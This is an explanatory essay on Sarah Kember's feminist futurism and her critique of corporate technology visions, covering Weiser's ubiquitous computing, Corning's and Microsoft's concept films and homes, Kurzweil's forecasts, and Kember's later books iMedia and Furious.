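# Sarah Kember's "Notes Towards a Feminist Futurist Manifesto" and the critique of technology futurism

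## The 2012 essay, its author and its setting

*Notes Towards a Feminist Futurist Manifesto* is an eight-page essay by Sarah Kember, a scholar of media and technology at Goldsmiths, University of London. It appeared in November 2012 in the first issue of the online feminist journal *Ada*. Feminist futurism is Kember's name for a feminist practice of imagining and writing futures, in opposition to those the technology industry puts forward. The underlying dispute is about who gets to describe the technological future, and what those descriptions imply about who earns, who cleans, who watches and who is watched. The essay's text was not available for this account, so it covers the essay's origins and related ideas and attributes no argument to the essay beyond its title.

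### Kember's work up to 2012

Kember is Professor of New Technologies of Communications at Goldsmiths and directs its publishing house, Goldsmiths Press. Her Goldsmiths staff page, *Professor Sarah Kember*, lists her fields as digital media, smart media, the future of publishing and feminist studies of science and technology. Her early book *Virtual Anxiety* (1998) dealt with photography and new technologies, and she has returned to the subject of photography several times since.

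*Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* followed in 2003. Artificial life is the attempt to build computer systems that behave like living things. In a typical experiment, a researcher fills part of a computer's memory with short programs that copy themselves, allows small copying errors, and watches which variants crowd out the rest. Some people in the field thought they were modelling evolution, while others thought the programs were alive. Kember asked what happens to the idea of life, and to feminist arguments about bodies, when biologists and computer scientists both start to describe life as information. She directed the question at cyberfeminism, the feminist theory and art that from the 1990s took up digital technology as a place for feminist politics.

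In 2012, the year of the essay, Kember and the media theorist Joanna Zylinska published *Life After New Media*. The book argues that scholars had spent too long on media as a series of objects (the computer, the phone, the e-reader) and should study mediation instead, meaning the processes by which technology, language and images shape what people can perceive and do. Kember and Zylinska treat taking a photograph, for example, as a cut rather than a recording of a scene. The photographer stops something that was moving and frames it, producing both a stable object and a position from which to look at it. Kember holds that nothing reaches us without some process of this kind. This claim is much stronger than the familiar one that media influence their audiences, because it leaves no unmediated view to compare the mediated one with. It applies especially to the future, which nobody can see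 except in somebody's words, pictures or models.

Kember was also working on robotics at this time. She was one of fourteen authors of *Principles of Robotics*, a short set of rules that came out of a 2010 meeting of British researchers and was reprinted in a journal in 2017. *Principles of Robotics* treats robots as manufactured products, holds people responsible for what robots do, and says designers should not deceive vulnerable users about a machine's nature. So before the 2012 essay, Kember had already met with engineers and computer scientists, including Joanna Bryson and Alan Winfield, to debate how people should talk about intelligent machines.

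Kember also writes fiction. She published a short story in 2010 and a novel, *The Optical Effects of Lightning*, in 2011, and Goldsmiths describes her as exploring the "fusion" of science and literary fiction. This probably helps explain why she would think of the future as something to write, since a novelist can invent a world to show what is odd about the present one without trying to predict what is coming.

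An older passage on the same staff page describes *Life After New Media* as her latest monograph, so the passage dates from between 2012 and her next book in 2016. It lists "a feminist critique of smart media" as current research. In 2013 she gave the opening lecture of the Centre for Feminist Research at Goldsmiths, titled "A Case for Feminist Futurism", with a subtitle about "doing smart media smarter". The *Ada* essay was thus part of a project that lasted several years, and its title is the earliest use of the futurist vocabulary in her listed work.

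### The journal and its first issue

The Fembot Collective, a group of feminist media scholars based at the University of Oregon, produced *Ada: A Journal of Gender, New Media, and Technology*. *Fembot Collective Launches Ada*, from the university's Center for the Study of Women in Society, described it as the first online feminist journal in its field to be both open-access and open-source, and invited readers to comment on the articles. The collective planned to publish two themed issues a year, with Carol Stabile as chief editor.

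Stabile and Kim Sawchuk edited *Ada*'s first issue, "Conversations Across the Field" (2012), invited its contributors, and wrote its seven-page introduction (Sawchuk and Stabile, 2012). According to the journal's self-description, which the archivist dusan (2012) posted under the title *Ada*, later issues would go through several levels of open peer review, but the first issue did not. This affects how much weight a reader should give Kember's eight-page essay. As an invited piece in a launch issue, it could stake out a position without the evidence expected of a research article. Kember later reviewed for the journal herself, and Gajjala and Stabile (2015) thanked her in their *Introduction* to the seventh issue as one of six invited reviewers.

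The other contributions to the issue give some idea of what worried feminist scholars of technology in 2012. Mia Consalvo wrote about harassment in video-game culture, and Lisa Nakamura about race, gender and sexuality in games. Anne Balsamo and Alexandra Juhasz described FemTechNet, a network of scholars who were planning a feminist alternative to the massive online courses that universities had just begun to sell. Krista Geneviève Lynes and Vicki Mayer also contributed. Much of this work concerned abuse that was already happening or courses that were about to start, whereas Kember's title refers to a more distant future.

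The title also places Kember in a line of manifestos. Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science, published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in 1985, the Australian art group VNS Matrix wrote a cyberfeminist manifesto in 1991, and the collective Laboria Cuboniks launched xenofeminism with another in 2015. Writers of manifestos usually speak as "we", declare a break and make demands. "Notes towards" is more tentative and suggests a draft that other people might take up or correct. Kember remained interested in the form. Some years later, in their book *Furious*, Bassett, Kember and O'Riordan considered moving on "from manifesto to manual".

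### Technology futurism and smart media

Technology futurism is the practice of presenting a particular technological future as coming or inevitable. Companies and technology promoters commonly do this in keynote speeches, trade-fair demonstrations and concept films, such as those that Microsoft and the glass manufacturer Corning released around 2011. An engineer who projects the price of computer chips, gives a range and says what would change the estimate is not practising technology futurism.

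The people who make these predictions often have the means to bring them about and a financial reason to want them believed. If investors, city planners and rival firms all become convinced that every home will soon contain networked appliances, they will fund, plan and design for such homes, and the prediction will come closer to being true partly because someone made it. Philosophers call a statement or image performative when it helps to bring about what it describes. Kember and Zylinska wrote about performativity in a 2010 article on whether media scholars could invent things as well as criticise them.

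Many confident predictions fail, however. Hong (2021), in *Technofutures in Stasis*, argues that technology culture promises endless novelty while the same few futures keep coming back, among them the smart office and the robot vacuum cleaner. Each new version carries assumptions about labour and gender, and Hong's point is that the retelling keeps those assumptions in circulation whether or not the machine ever works. If that is right, such pictures can be performative even when the predictions fail, and a critic of technology futurism should pay less attention to whether the gadget arrived on time and more to the household around it.

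Many of these recycled pictures go back to ubiquitous computing, a plan to move computers off the desktop and into everyday objects until people stop noticing them. Mark Weiser, a scientist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto (PARC), worked on it from around 1990 and presented it to general readers in *Scientific American*, partly through a fictional account of a day in the life of a woman named Sal. The idea led to a field of research and many near-synonyms ("pervasive computing", "everyware", "ambient intelligence"), which people use loosely and nobody has managed to define precisely. Kember adapted the last of these for the title of a 2013 chapter, "Ambient Intelligent Photography".

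Most people have met this plan through smart media, which are devices, materials and surroundings that sense, compute and respond to their users. Examples include smartphones, networked glass and automated homes. A smart heating system records when residents come and go, works out a pattern, and warms the house before they get back. It may seem to them to know what they want. According to the notice for Kember's 2015 re:publica talk, *Smart Cities, Gender and Privacy*, people call such technologies smart because they appear to be aware of our needs, but those needs are identified from data we generate ourselves. The heating system may predict less accurately for residents who have irregular routines or who live with someone whose routine dominates the record.

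Cameras had been developing in the same direction, which is presumably how Kember, a scholar of photography, came to the subject. The software in a camera with face recognition searches the image for patterns typical of a face, measures the face it finds, and compares the measurements with stored ones to identify the person. Kember wrote about this in 2011 and 2014, under the heading of "smart photography".

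### What "masculinist" means

In this debate, "masculinist" describes ideas and practices that treat a male standpoint as neutral and universal. Both women and men can adopt or avoid them. For example, a woman who runs a technology company can give a masculinist account of the home of the future if she describes it from the position of someone who has never had to do the laundry.

The background is a feminist debate about knowledge, which Hammang, Monteleone and Selkirk (2017) summarise in *Feminist Futurisms (a HASTAC@ASU Bibliography)*. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted Marx's argument that material life shapes what people understand. She argued that women have a more complete view than men of how the gender order works, because they live under it without controlling it. One difficulty is that Hartsock writes as if all women shared one life. Haraway's essay "Situated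 Knowledges" attacked the "god-trick", in which a scientist claims to see everything from no place in particular. Such knowledge is disembodied, because it leaves out the knower's body and social position. But Haraway also refused to romanticise the view from below. She argued that every view is partial, and that reliable knowledge comes from putting many partial views together, with each knower answerable for where she or he stands.

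Haraway's standard would require a futurist to say who is predicting, on whose behalf, and from what experience of the offices and kitchens depicted. Most promotional visions of the future leave all of this out. Kember later adopted this vocabulary, writing in her 2016 book *iMedia* of "masculine disembodied knowledge practices" among media theorists.

It is harder to show that the standpoint behind a supposedly neutral description is a male one rather than a rich one, a white one or simply an engineer's. The same bibliography includes work by Safiya Noble, a scholar of race and the internet, who traces the popular idea of the internet as a tool of empowerment to the experience of white, middle-class male consumers. On her account, gender is part of the problem alongside race and class, which the word "masculinist" leaves out. The introduction to Hammang and colleagues' list seems to allow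 for this when it refers to the "often masculinist and white discourses" of popular futurists.

Afrofuturist writers and artists challenge the assumption that technology and progress belong to someone else, and many of them insist on tying the future to the history of the black diaspora, while other futurists prefer a clean break with the past. Alison Kafer, who writes on feminism and disability, argues in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013) that disabled people mostly appear in pictures of the future as a sign that something has gone wrong, so they need to imagine futures that include them. Feminist futurism likewise has to object to existing pictures of the future and supply another. Kember's phrase from 2013, "doing smart media smarter", suggests that she expected the alternative to include the technology.

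## How technology companies and AI promoters picture the future

### Weiser's disappearing computers

Mark Weiser's case for ubiquitous computing began with the complaint that people were having to adapt to computers, which many of its later critics would share. A desktop machine in 1991 kept its user in a chair, looking at a screen and thinking about the machine. In notes for talks that Hong found in the archives, Weiser and his colleagues proposed to "put human beings first" by designing computers to suit human bodies and minds. Weiser's article in *Scientific American* that year, "The Computer for the 21st Century", opens with the sentence "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." Weiser thought computers could recede as writing does when a literate person takes in a street sign without noticing that they are reading.

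His group at PARC worked on devices in three sizes. The PARCTab fitted in one hand, the PARCPad was a large tablet, and the Liveboard was an electronic whiteboard that several people could write on at once, including someone in another place. Files would pass from one device to another as their owner walked around the building.

Sal, the woman in Weiser's story, is an office worker whose alarm clock asks if she wants coffee. In *Futures in the making*, Kinsley (2012) quotes a passage about her working day, in which she shares an assignment with a colleague, Joe. They have given each other access to their locations and screens. Sal keeps miniature copies of Joe's displays in a back corner of her desk. They are too small to read, but she notices them changing and feels more in touch with his work. None of this required artificial intelligence. Weiser wrote that a computer could adapt usefully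 without it, just by knowing which room it was in.

The magazine's editor had asked for an article that would set an agenda, not a "catalogue of widgets", and over several months of drafts Weiser cut most of the data rates and network details. According to Hong, Bill Gates was recommending the article to Microsoft's executives within days of its release.

### Two company films

Twenty years later, companies were putting similar scenes on film. Corning made *A Day Made of Glass* for an investors' day in February 2011, according to MediaPost's *Video (Really) Everywhere*, and it became an unexpected hit on YouTube. The agency's awards entry at Cannes Lions (2011) describes the cast as a mother, a father, two daughters and "even Grandma". A woman named Jennifer checks her email and plans her morning at the bathroom mirror, which is also a screen. So are the kitchen counter, fridge and stove.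 The family can video-call distant relatives on the countertop, where one of the girls also puts her trainers. The film also shows a glass car dashboard, interactive glass for working and shopping, and a thin, bendable sheet of glass for reading a novel.

Corning was open about the film's commercial purpose. According to the awards entry, the film was meant to change how people saw "an often overlooked company" and so extend its business. Lisa Burns, who managed the project, said in Corning's *Making Magic* that the company hoped other inventors would design with glass and bring it future business. The chief executive, Wendell Weeks, did not promise that the film's scenes would come true. "While we're not saying that it will develop exactly as we've envisioned," he said in *A Day Made of Glass… Made Possible by Corning* (2011), "we do know that this world is being created as we speak." His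 caveat is reasonable, but the claim that this world is already being created is technology futurism.

Corning scientists Badrinarayan and Bocko (2012) rated each effect in the film on a five-step scale in *A Path to the Realization of "A Day Made of Glass"*. The scale ran from "Here & Now" and "Just Add Money" to "Very Challenging". They noted that mirrors with built-in displays already existed but were very expensive, showed only television and did not respond to touch. Existing technology could add touch, but the mirror would also need a way to switch between reflecting and displaying. They also listed more mundane obstacles, such as fingerprints. Corning did a similar exercise for the public in the "Unpacked" edition of the second film, in which a host stops at various scenes to explain which of the technologies are possible (Corning, *A Day Made of Glass FAQs*).

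Microsoft's film shows a prototype of a future home. In the scene described in the re:publica notice for Kember's 2015 talk, "Janet" bakes bread in the kitchen on a smart cooking platter while her husband listens to music on an elaborate hi-fi with his feet on the living-room table. Kember later objected to this division of labour.

The company also built a full-scale version of such a home at its headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, and the kitchen counter works much as Janet's platter seems to. Microsoft (2012) explained in a blog post that groceries and appliances carry small radio tags, which readers in the counter detect. If someone puts down a bag of flour and a food blender, the counter checks that there are eggs in the fridge and projects an offer of the blender's manual or a recipe for bread or cookies. When someone puts a souvenir Eiffel Tower on the bookcase, the surrounding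 picture frames fill with photographs of Paris, because the souvenir's tag links the place of purchase to pictures taken at the same time.

Elsewhere in the house, sensors detect when plants need water, and a computer with a woman's voice, Grace, reads out appointments and helps the residents check on a grandmother or remember their medicine. CNNMoney reported that Microsoft named Grace after the computer pioneer Grace Hopper. The teenager's bedroom has walls that change with the occupant's mood. Its designers thought the room looked too clean for a teenager's, so they scattered clothes and candy wrappers around it. The night cleaning crew kept picking everything up, and the designers took a while to realize this.

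Jonathan Cluts, who led the team behind the house, said in a company article, "We're not trying to be predictive" (Microsoft, 2011). He said the aim was to show interesting possibilities and let the product teams choose among them. In the same article Craig Mundie, the executive who created the house, called it a showcase for a vision that he and others had been "evangelizing". A company can hold both views if it is unsure which gadgets will sell but certain that people will soon talk to their kitchens. But Cluts's caveat applies only to the gadgets, and visitors may not notice that nobody has said the same about the kind of household they would serve.

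### Kurzweil and the AI laboratories

Ray Kurzweil's future, unlike Weiser's, depends on machines becoming intelligent. Kurzweil, an American inventor, set out his forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He begins with a graph of how much computing a fixed sum of money has bought since about 1900, from electromechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to chips. The amount rises exponentially because, Kurzweil argues, each generation of technology helps engineers build the next. Such growth is easy to underestimate, since a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. Kurzweil extended the curve past his estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. By the singularity he means a period of change so fast and deep that it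 transforms human life irreversibly, as people merge with their machines.

The first part of this argument is ordinary engineering projection. The step from cheap computing to intelligence is doubtful, because nobody knew in 2005 how much computation a mind needs or whether computation is enough. To his credit, Kurzweil gave years for his predictions, so people can check them.

The people running AI laboratories now talk about much shorter periods. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Definitions of the term vary, but Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a demanding test, in which engineers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed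 in 1915. Because it has a definition, a date and a test, this is a better forecast than anything in the company films, whether or not such a system arrives by late 2029.

Kurzweil's prediction that AI would reach human level by 2029 would have sounded eccentric in 2012, when Kember published her essay. AI systems now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. People who took the prediction seriously in 2012 were probably closer to being right than those who laughed at it. This progress does not establish his 2045 date for the singularity or his claim that people and machines will merge, which depend on several further assumptions.

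### Reasons for making such forecasts

The best practical argument for these visions is that they let people who do not work together plan for the same thing. Corning cannot sell glass for interactive mirrors unless other firms make the displays, software and networks, and those firms have little reason to start alone. The film brought some of them in. By July 2012 it and its two companion pieces had about 21 million views, and Corning (2012) reported collaborations with industries it did not usually deal with. One viewer, a student named Dave Krawczyk, liked Jennifer's mirror so much that he later co-founded a company to make one. The version he showed at a trade fair in 2017 took voice commands, so the user did not have to touch it.

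Visions can serve the same purpose inside a laboratory. In 2008 Kinsley interviewed researchers at technology companies in Silicon Valley. One, formerly at HP Labs, said a vision gives funders a "visual shorthand" that excites them and "keeps the money flowing", but can also lead people astray. A researcher at PARC said the group there used the phrase "harmonious interaction". It was too vague to work on directly, so they divided it into machines that anticipate needs, machines that are natural to use, and machines that are everywhere, and set up projects under each, such as using a phone's sensors to detect what its owner needs. Public funding also followed Weiser's vision. A British research collaboration received over £10 million between 2000 and 2006, and the European Union distributed more than €40 million between 2000 and 2004 under the name "Disappearing Computer".

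Promoters mostly agree with their critics that pictures of the future are performative, meaning that they help bring about what they describe. Promoters think this is their purpose. Weiser told a funder in 1990 that his group was "predicting by inventing". That seems unobjectionable if the invention is a good one, but who had a say in choosing it is a harder question.

A mock-up does give people a chance to refuse. Researchers at PARC used a method they called a time machine, in which they built at great expense what would later be cheap and common, and lived with it to see what happened. Microsoft did something similar with its house. In 2000 the team fitted an iris scanner to the front door. An iris identifies a person far more reliably than a fingerprint, but "people hated it", Cluts said, and nobody wanted to stand there having an eye scanned. It is much better to learn this in one house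 than after selling the scanner widely. However, the house was not open to the public, and its visitors included presidents, celebrities and Microsoft's business partners, who are unlikely to do the cleaning in a house like this.

Publishing a vision, for example in a film on YouTube, also exposes a company to criticism and embarrassment. When Corning released its second film, the American Ceramic Society pointed out that technology firms tend to keep such ideas private, partly for fear of being wrong.

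Promoters also warn about the technologies they promote. Weiser wrote in the 1991 article that hundreds of networked computers in every room, able to sense people nearby, could make earlier totalitarianism look like anarchy. He thought encryption could prevent this if engineers built it in from the start. Kurzweil gave a long chapter to the dangers of the technologies he looked forward to. In 2023 Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the signatories may have called their products dangerous partly to suggest that they are powerful, but such a warning is unlikely to reassure customers, and it could be correct whatever the motive.

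Some of these predictions came true. When the Microsoft house opened in 1994, it had "audio on demand", which the NZ Herald credits with anticipating the streaming of any song into the home. That was a good prediction at a time when most people bought music on discs. The prediction of digital picture frames also came true, partly because a man who heard Mundie describe the idea in a speech went on to found a company that sold them.

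Ubiquitous computing did not arrive on Weiser's timetable. His 1990 proposal to DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended with "December, 1993. This work ends, the future begins." His 1994 application for more money repeated the line with the date changed to the end of 1997. The Liveboard was the only one of PARC's ubiquitous-computing devices to reach the market before he died in 1999. He had left PARC to found a company, but it closed within about a year. Yet in a 2011 book that Kinsley quotes, Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell judged that one person using many small networked computers was by then "a reality for many people".

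A Microsoft film of 1999, which ScienceAlert later checked against the present, shows the same mixture. A woman named Robin sees on a map where her husband's car is and calls to ask him to make a stop on the way. Many families now do this. But Robin does it on a desktop computer in the kitchen, because Microsoft had built nearly everything in the film around the PC and ignored mobile devices. These cases are hand-picked, and when a house gets new prototypes every two years, some of them are bound to be right. Still, the cases suggest that the forecasters were better at guessing what people would want to do with computers than which machine they would use, or when.

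## How Kember developed the argument in later work on smart media

Kember gave the lecture *A Case for Feminist Futurism* on 10 October 2013, eleven months after the *Ada* essay. The title was firmer, with "a case for" replacing "notes towards", and the subtitle linked the project to smart media. Goldsmiths has no text of the lecture on file, so it is hard to say how she made the case.

By 2015, when she spoke at the re:publica conference, Kember was working from promotional films and brochures for smart homes, and found the households in them surprisingly conservative. In their notice for the talk, the organisers suggested that traditional roles might calm people's fear of new technology. If so, the old-fashioned household is a sales technique, and companies could drop it once customers were used to the devices. In her book on the subject, Kember is less hopeful and treats the division of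 labour as part of what the companies are selling.

That book, *iMedia: The Gendering of Objects, Environments and Smart Materials*, was published at the end of 2015 but dated 2016. Its links with her other work of 2015 are easy to document. The heroine of its fiction has the same name as Janet, who bakes bread in the Microsoft film discussed at re:publica. In *Uncloaking humour*, Kember (2015) called smart media a sexist "theatre of the absurd" and her own defence of humour "seemingly perverse", and she used nearly the same words in the book's conclusion. The link with the 2012 essay is an inference. *iMedia* shares the lecture's subject and contains a two-part manifesto that looks like the finished version of the "notes". But none of the chapter titles mentions feminist futurism, and Kember may have written the manifesto afresh.

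### Glass and Cinderella

*iMedia* is a short book, about 120 pages, in which essays alternate with the manifesto and two excerpts from an unfinished novel. The preface reprints a thread from an Apple forum whose users try to work out what the "i" in iPod and iPad stands for. One was told "internet" when buying an iMac in 1998, another had assumed for ten years that it meant "interactive", and somebody proposes "injoyable". "Imedia" is Kember's word for smart media together with the industry and the theory that promote them. She uses the confusion over the "i" to ask what has happened to the other "I", the person who is speaking.

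Her main example is glass, which people tend to forget when they look through it. Kember (2016), in *iMedia Manifesto Part I*, follows the designer Ezio Manzini in asking what glass does rather than what it is. She argues that glass still seems neutral while it helps to make the world people see through it. In Corning's film, a bathroom mirror shows a woman named Jennifer her email. Somebody decided that a mirror should do this, and that her working day should start before she leaves the bathroom. Because the display looks like a plain view of how things are, Jennifer is less likely to ask who arranged it or to think of arranging it differently.

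Little of this depends on the physical properties of glass. A phone involves the same decisions, as does a plastic loudspeaker that reads out the same emails. Glass is probably best understood as Kember's symbol for any device that people stop noticing. Weiser thought a technology had succeeded when this happened, but for Kember it is the point at which users stop seeing the choices that other people have made for them.

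Much of what appears on the glass in the films is work. Saramifar, who reviewed the book in 2016 for the London School of Economics' book blog, describes one of Kember's examples, in which a woman sees her work schedule on a sheet of display glass while cooking on the same material. She still does the cooking despite the new equipment, and her employer can now reach her at the stove. Kember calls this the "re-traditionalization" of gender roles.

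Kember uses Cinderella to represent this labour. In the fairy tale, Cinderella does the housework and the prince identifies her by a glass slipper. Kember casts both the woman and the glass as Cinderella. She writes that glass now works "unloved and un-seen" and is becoming an intelligent skin around the bodies it serves. The double role makes the chapter harder to follow, but it connects smart glass with housework. A counter that keeps track of the eggs and suggests a recipe does some of what a household once expected of a servant or a wife, and its makers present this work as effortless, much as people used to describe housework.

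Some women may like the products Kember criticises. These include underwear from Durex that lets another person stimulate the wearer through a phone app, which she considers sexist and regressive. Saramifar objects that she leaves no room for a woman who enjoys being a sexual object, though he concedes that readers may attribute his disagreement to his gender. The objection also applies to other products, since plenty of people would like a mirror that told them the weather. Kember can reply that she is criticising designers' assumptions about women, which can be sexist even when customers are happy. This reply works for the films, whose makers chose who would be shown cooking. It is weaker for the underwear, because its effect on a woman's standing depends a good deal on who is using it with whom, and why.

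At the end of her third chapter, Kember tries to describe an alternative for women to the schedule on the glass. She distinguishes "potential", the finely divided clock time that structures women's work, from "potentia", the lifetimes in which women become many different things. (*Potentia* is a Latin word for power that philosophers have taken from Spinoza.) Genova (2018), in *Smart writing*, finds it unclear how this distinction can provide an alternative. It looks like another opposition, although Kember has just criticised the feminist philosophers Rosi Braidotti and Elizabeth Grosz for falling back on oppositions.

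Trettien's reading notes, *Kember 2016*, quote a later passage from the second part of the manifesto, in which Kember pairs potential with productivity and potentia with becoming, and describes a woman as living in the tension between them. On that reading, twenty minutes saved by a smart oven belong to potential if a work call fills them and to potentia if the user can decide what to do with them. This distinction helps a little, but it doesn't show how to keep the twenty minutes from being scheduled, so Genova's complaint still stands.

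### Object-oriented ontology and the missing speaker

Much of the book's introduction is about philosophers. Object-oriented ontology, associated with Graham Harman and Ian Bogost, gives all objects equal standing and does not privilege their relation to humans. Harman complains that philosophers have long focused on the gap between the mind and the world and left the world itself to physicists. He wants philosophy to address how objects affect each other even when no one is watching, as when fire melts glass. Bogost asks what it is like to be a computer. He also favours lists of unrelated things because they avoid the human habit of turning everything into a story.

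Kember opens with her own list, which runs from the smartphone through the smart bra and the smart toilet to "Google Glass (RIP)". She says her list has an author and is incomplete, and she thinks the same is true of Bogost's lists. She also quotes a 2013 story by Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen of Google about a morning in an automated apartment. The resident, addressed as "you", conducts the apartment like an orchestra. A clean suit comes out of the closet because the calendar shows an important meeting. The computer suggests chores for the housekeeping robots, and "you" approve the chores. It also predicts that the coffee will run out next Wednesday and recommends a larger container that is on sale. Kember points out that this supposedly neutral citizen is surrounded by kitchens, chores and coffee, which have long been associated with women, and that Schmidt and Cohen pass over this quickly.

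Her evidence against Bogost is an anecdote from his own book. For a conference on object-oriented ontology, he had made a website that displayed pictures of assorted things. When a woman showed the site to her dean at a women's college, it reportedly displayed a woman in a bunny suit. Bogost grudgingly changed the program, then asked in print whether women, girls and "sexiness" were to have no place in being alongside "chipmunks, lighthouses and galoshes". For Kember, the way he tells the story shows whom he expects to share the joke, and that his list is a piece of writing with an author and an audience. She makes a related point about Harman, who says he wants to speak of wood itself but in her view spends his time placing himself in a history of great philosophers.

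Readers are less likely to ask what a speaker has left out when nobody in particular seems to be speaking. Kember thinks the philosophers and the technology companies both write this way. They describe things that simply exist, or soon will, without asking who is describing them or what that person stands to gain. The fascination with objects, she writes, "serves to align markets and metaphysics". She calls the philosophy compatible with the industry's goals "if not necessarily complicit". This is a weak charge, because many philosophies are compatible with selling phones. To support a stronger one, she would need to show that a company had made some use of this philosophy.

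Saramifar thinks Kember criticizes Bogost's rhetoric more than his theory, and says that nobody can dismiss a philosophical approach because of how its author expresses it. The book allows a reply, because Bogost claims that lists escape from storytelling. If his own lists include a joke for a particular audience, that is evidence against his claim as well as a lapse of taste. But it isn't evidence against his main doctrine, that all things equally exist but "do not exist equally". He can say without contradiction that a woman and a lighthouse are equally real and that women are underpaid. Kember's better point is that his philosophy gives him no reason to discuss women's pay.

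### Janet Smart

Kember's answer to the missing speaker is for feminists to write. In the conclusion to *iMedia*, she answers the old political question "What is to be done?" with "Write!" Her model is Haraway, whose invented figures, such as the cyborg, give readers a new way to think about nature and technology without asking them to be for or against either. Kember proposes writing parody and irony, though she admits that both can fail and reinforce the sexism they mock. In *Uncloaking humour*, she defends them by arguing that the sexism of smart media often already takes the form of a joke, so feminists have to use humour to oppose it.

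Kember puts this into practice in the excerpts from the novel, *A Day in the Life of Janet Smart*. She begins with Microsoft's film by noticing that Janet is working and her husband is not. The platter is supposed to be the interesting thing in the scene, and a viewer watching it may not wonder why the husband is in the other room.

Kember then gives Janet a life off camera. The novel is set under a regime called Global Democratic Capitalism, in which, as Genova explains, people are good citizens to the extent that they consume or might consume. Janet Smart works for a government agency that uses a humanoid prediction system to monitor the public's "pre-consumption". According to Gotkin's *Review of iMedia*, she has trouble with the speech recognition meant to let her control a system in her house remotely. Her five-year-old daughter has named the system "fart", so Janet has to keep saying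 the word, presumably while away from home.

This silly joke restores several things the film leaves out. The machine fails, and the woman has to spend time making herself understood. A child lives in the house and has used the technology in a way no designer would show in a promotional film. The household's data also goes somewhere. Schmidt and Cohen present the computer's forecast about the coffee as a convenience for the drinker, but in the novel, forecasting what people will buy is a branch of government, and Janet earns her living from it.

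The tone changes when Janet sees a scene in which she appears inside a "Moogle Earthtechnics Bio-Home", a home for the earliest settlers on Mars. She had earlier been horrified to realise that her daughter might be an ideal candidate for the mission. Gotkin finds the parody complex and moving, and this episode shows why. A company can film an attractive home on Mars without considering whose children would have to go there. Kember seems not to have finished the novel, which Goldsmiths Press' staff profile, *Sarah Kember*, lists as current work under a provisional title.

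### *Furious*

Kember wrote *Furious: Technological Feminism and Digital Futures* (2020) with Caroline Bassett and Kate O'Riordan. Glass, Cinderella and Janet appear again, as they did in *iMedia*, but the three authors call themselves a "composite writing body", and the arguments belong to all of them.

The later work mainly adds an account of how a story can come to look like fact. Bassett and colleagues describe a sequence in which researchers and companies turn bodies into text, text into data, and data into a diagram. In genetics, one of their examples, scientists sequence a genome, store it as data, and print it as a "book of life", which then seems to be a fact that nobody wrote. Bassett and colleagues object when people treat the diagram as the only possible answer and forget the bodies and decisions that went into it, but they see nothing wrong with the steps themselves.

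Bassett, Kember and O'Riordan think that company blueprints, vision films and prototypes are also science fiction, although companies present them as reality that has not quite arrived. A novelist who describes a glass kitchen leaves readers free to wonder whether they would want one, while a company that calls the same kitchen a prototype encourages them to get ready for it. Bassett, Kember and O'Riordan say that their own book is a story too, so they cannot claim to be correcting fiction with fact. They are asking companies to admit that their futures are fiction, and making room for other people's stories.

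The charge that companies deny telling stories is a little too strong, given the caveats from Corning's chief executive and the head of Microsoft's model home. But those caveats were only about the gadgets, and the argument in *Furious* applies to the rest of the message.

*Furious* also broadens the figure of Cinderella to include anyone whom digital devices serve in order to collect data. The authors still put her in the kitchen, and compare Microsoft's glass kitchen with the melamine one that Monsanto promoted in the 1950s. They add that the role comes with assumptions about whiteness, heterosexuality and class, which a critique of masculinism alone would miss. They also concede that a technology that offers everyone personal service is seductive. This partly answers Saramifar, since it explains why people enjoy the devices. But it treats their enjoyment only as a way to get their data,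 so the argument still doesn't account for a woman who has thought about the exchange and likes it. The authors also leave Genova's difficulty unresolved, because they write that Cinderella is both potential and potentia and cannot choose which, but do not define either word.

The longest chapter is "Bland Ambition? Automation's Missing Visions". Its title suggests that people have imagined too little for automation to do, which is a different worry from the usual one about lost jobs. This fits with the opening chapter, where Kember and her co-authors say they have "no problem with automation per se" and call the division between bodies and machines last century's debate. They do care about which work automation removes and who notices, and they observe that scullery maids are now redundant. Their own example is writing. Kember and her co-authors value the gap between having something to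 say and seeing it written down because it gives a writer time to think, and predictive text and voice recognition close that gap. In 2020 this worry was mainly about phone keyboards, but it applies to much more of what people write now that chatbots will write the whole letter.

### Publications and statements since 2020

Kember's more recent work is mostly about publishing. The only later item on her Goldsmiths page is *Householding* (2024), an article on the feminist ecological economics of publishing, in an issue of the journal *Culture Machine* titled "Publishing After Progress". She explained why Goldsmiths Press sells printed books as well as publishing online in an interview for the publishers' association OIPA, *Five minutes with Prof Sarah Kember, Director, Goldsmiths Press* (2023). She said she had taught students for decades that "tech progress is an ideology" and that new technologies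 combine with old ones more often than they replace them. Her remark is about replacement, and she could still accept that AI systems have become far more capable.

The Centre for Investigative Journalism's undated speaker profile, *Sarah Kember*, says that she works on gender and artificial intelligence and mentions her articles on face recognition. She appears to have published nothing since 2020 on the risks of advanced AI or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

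## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Moore's law, the best-known forecast in computing, came true partly because engineers believed it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and chip makers treated the prediction as a target and met it for decades. Kinsley calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also notes that Weiser assumed the doubling would continue when he planned ubiquitous computing, so Weiser's forecast depended on Moore's.

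Kember treats corporate futures as performative stories, while their promoters defend them as reasonable expectations. Moore's law was both a performative story and a reasonable expectation. Showing that an industry wanted a prediction to come true does not refute it, and promoters cannot use its accuracy to rule out that people worked to bring it about. The same applies to forecasts about AI. Investors who expect human-level AI within three years may fund the computers that bring it about, and the resulting systems would be just as capable as if the forecast had played no part.

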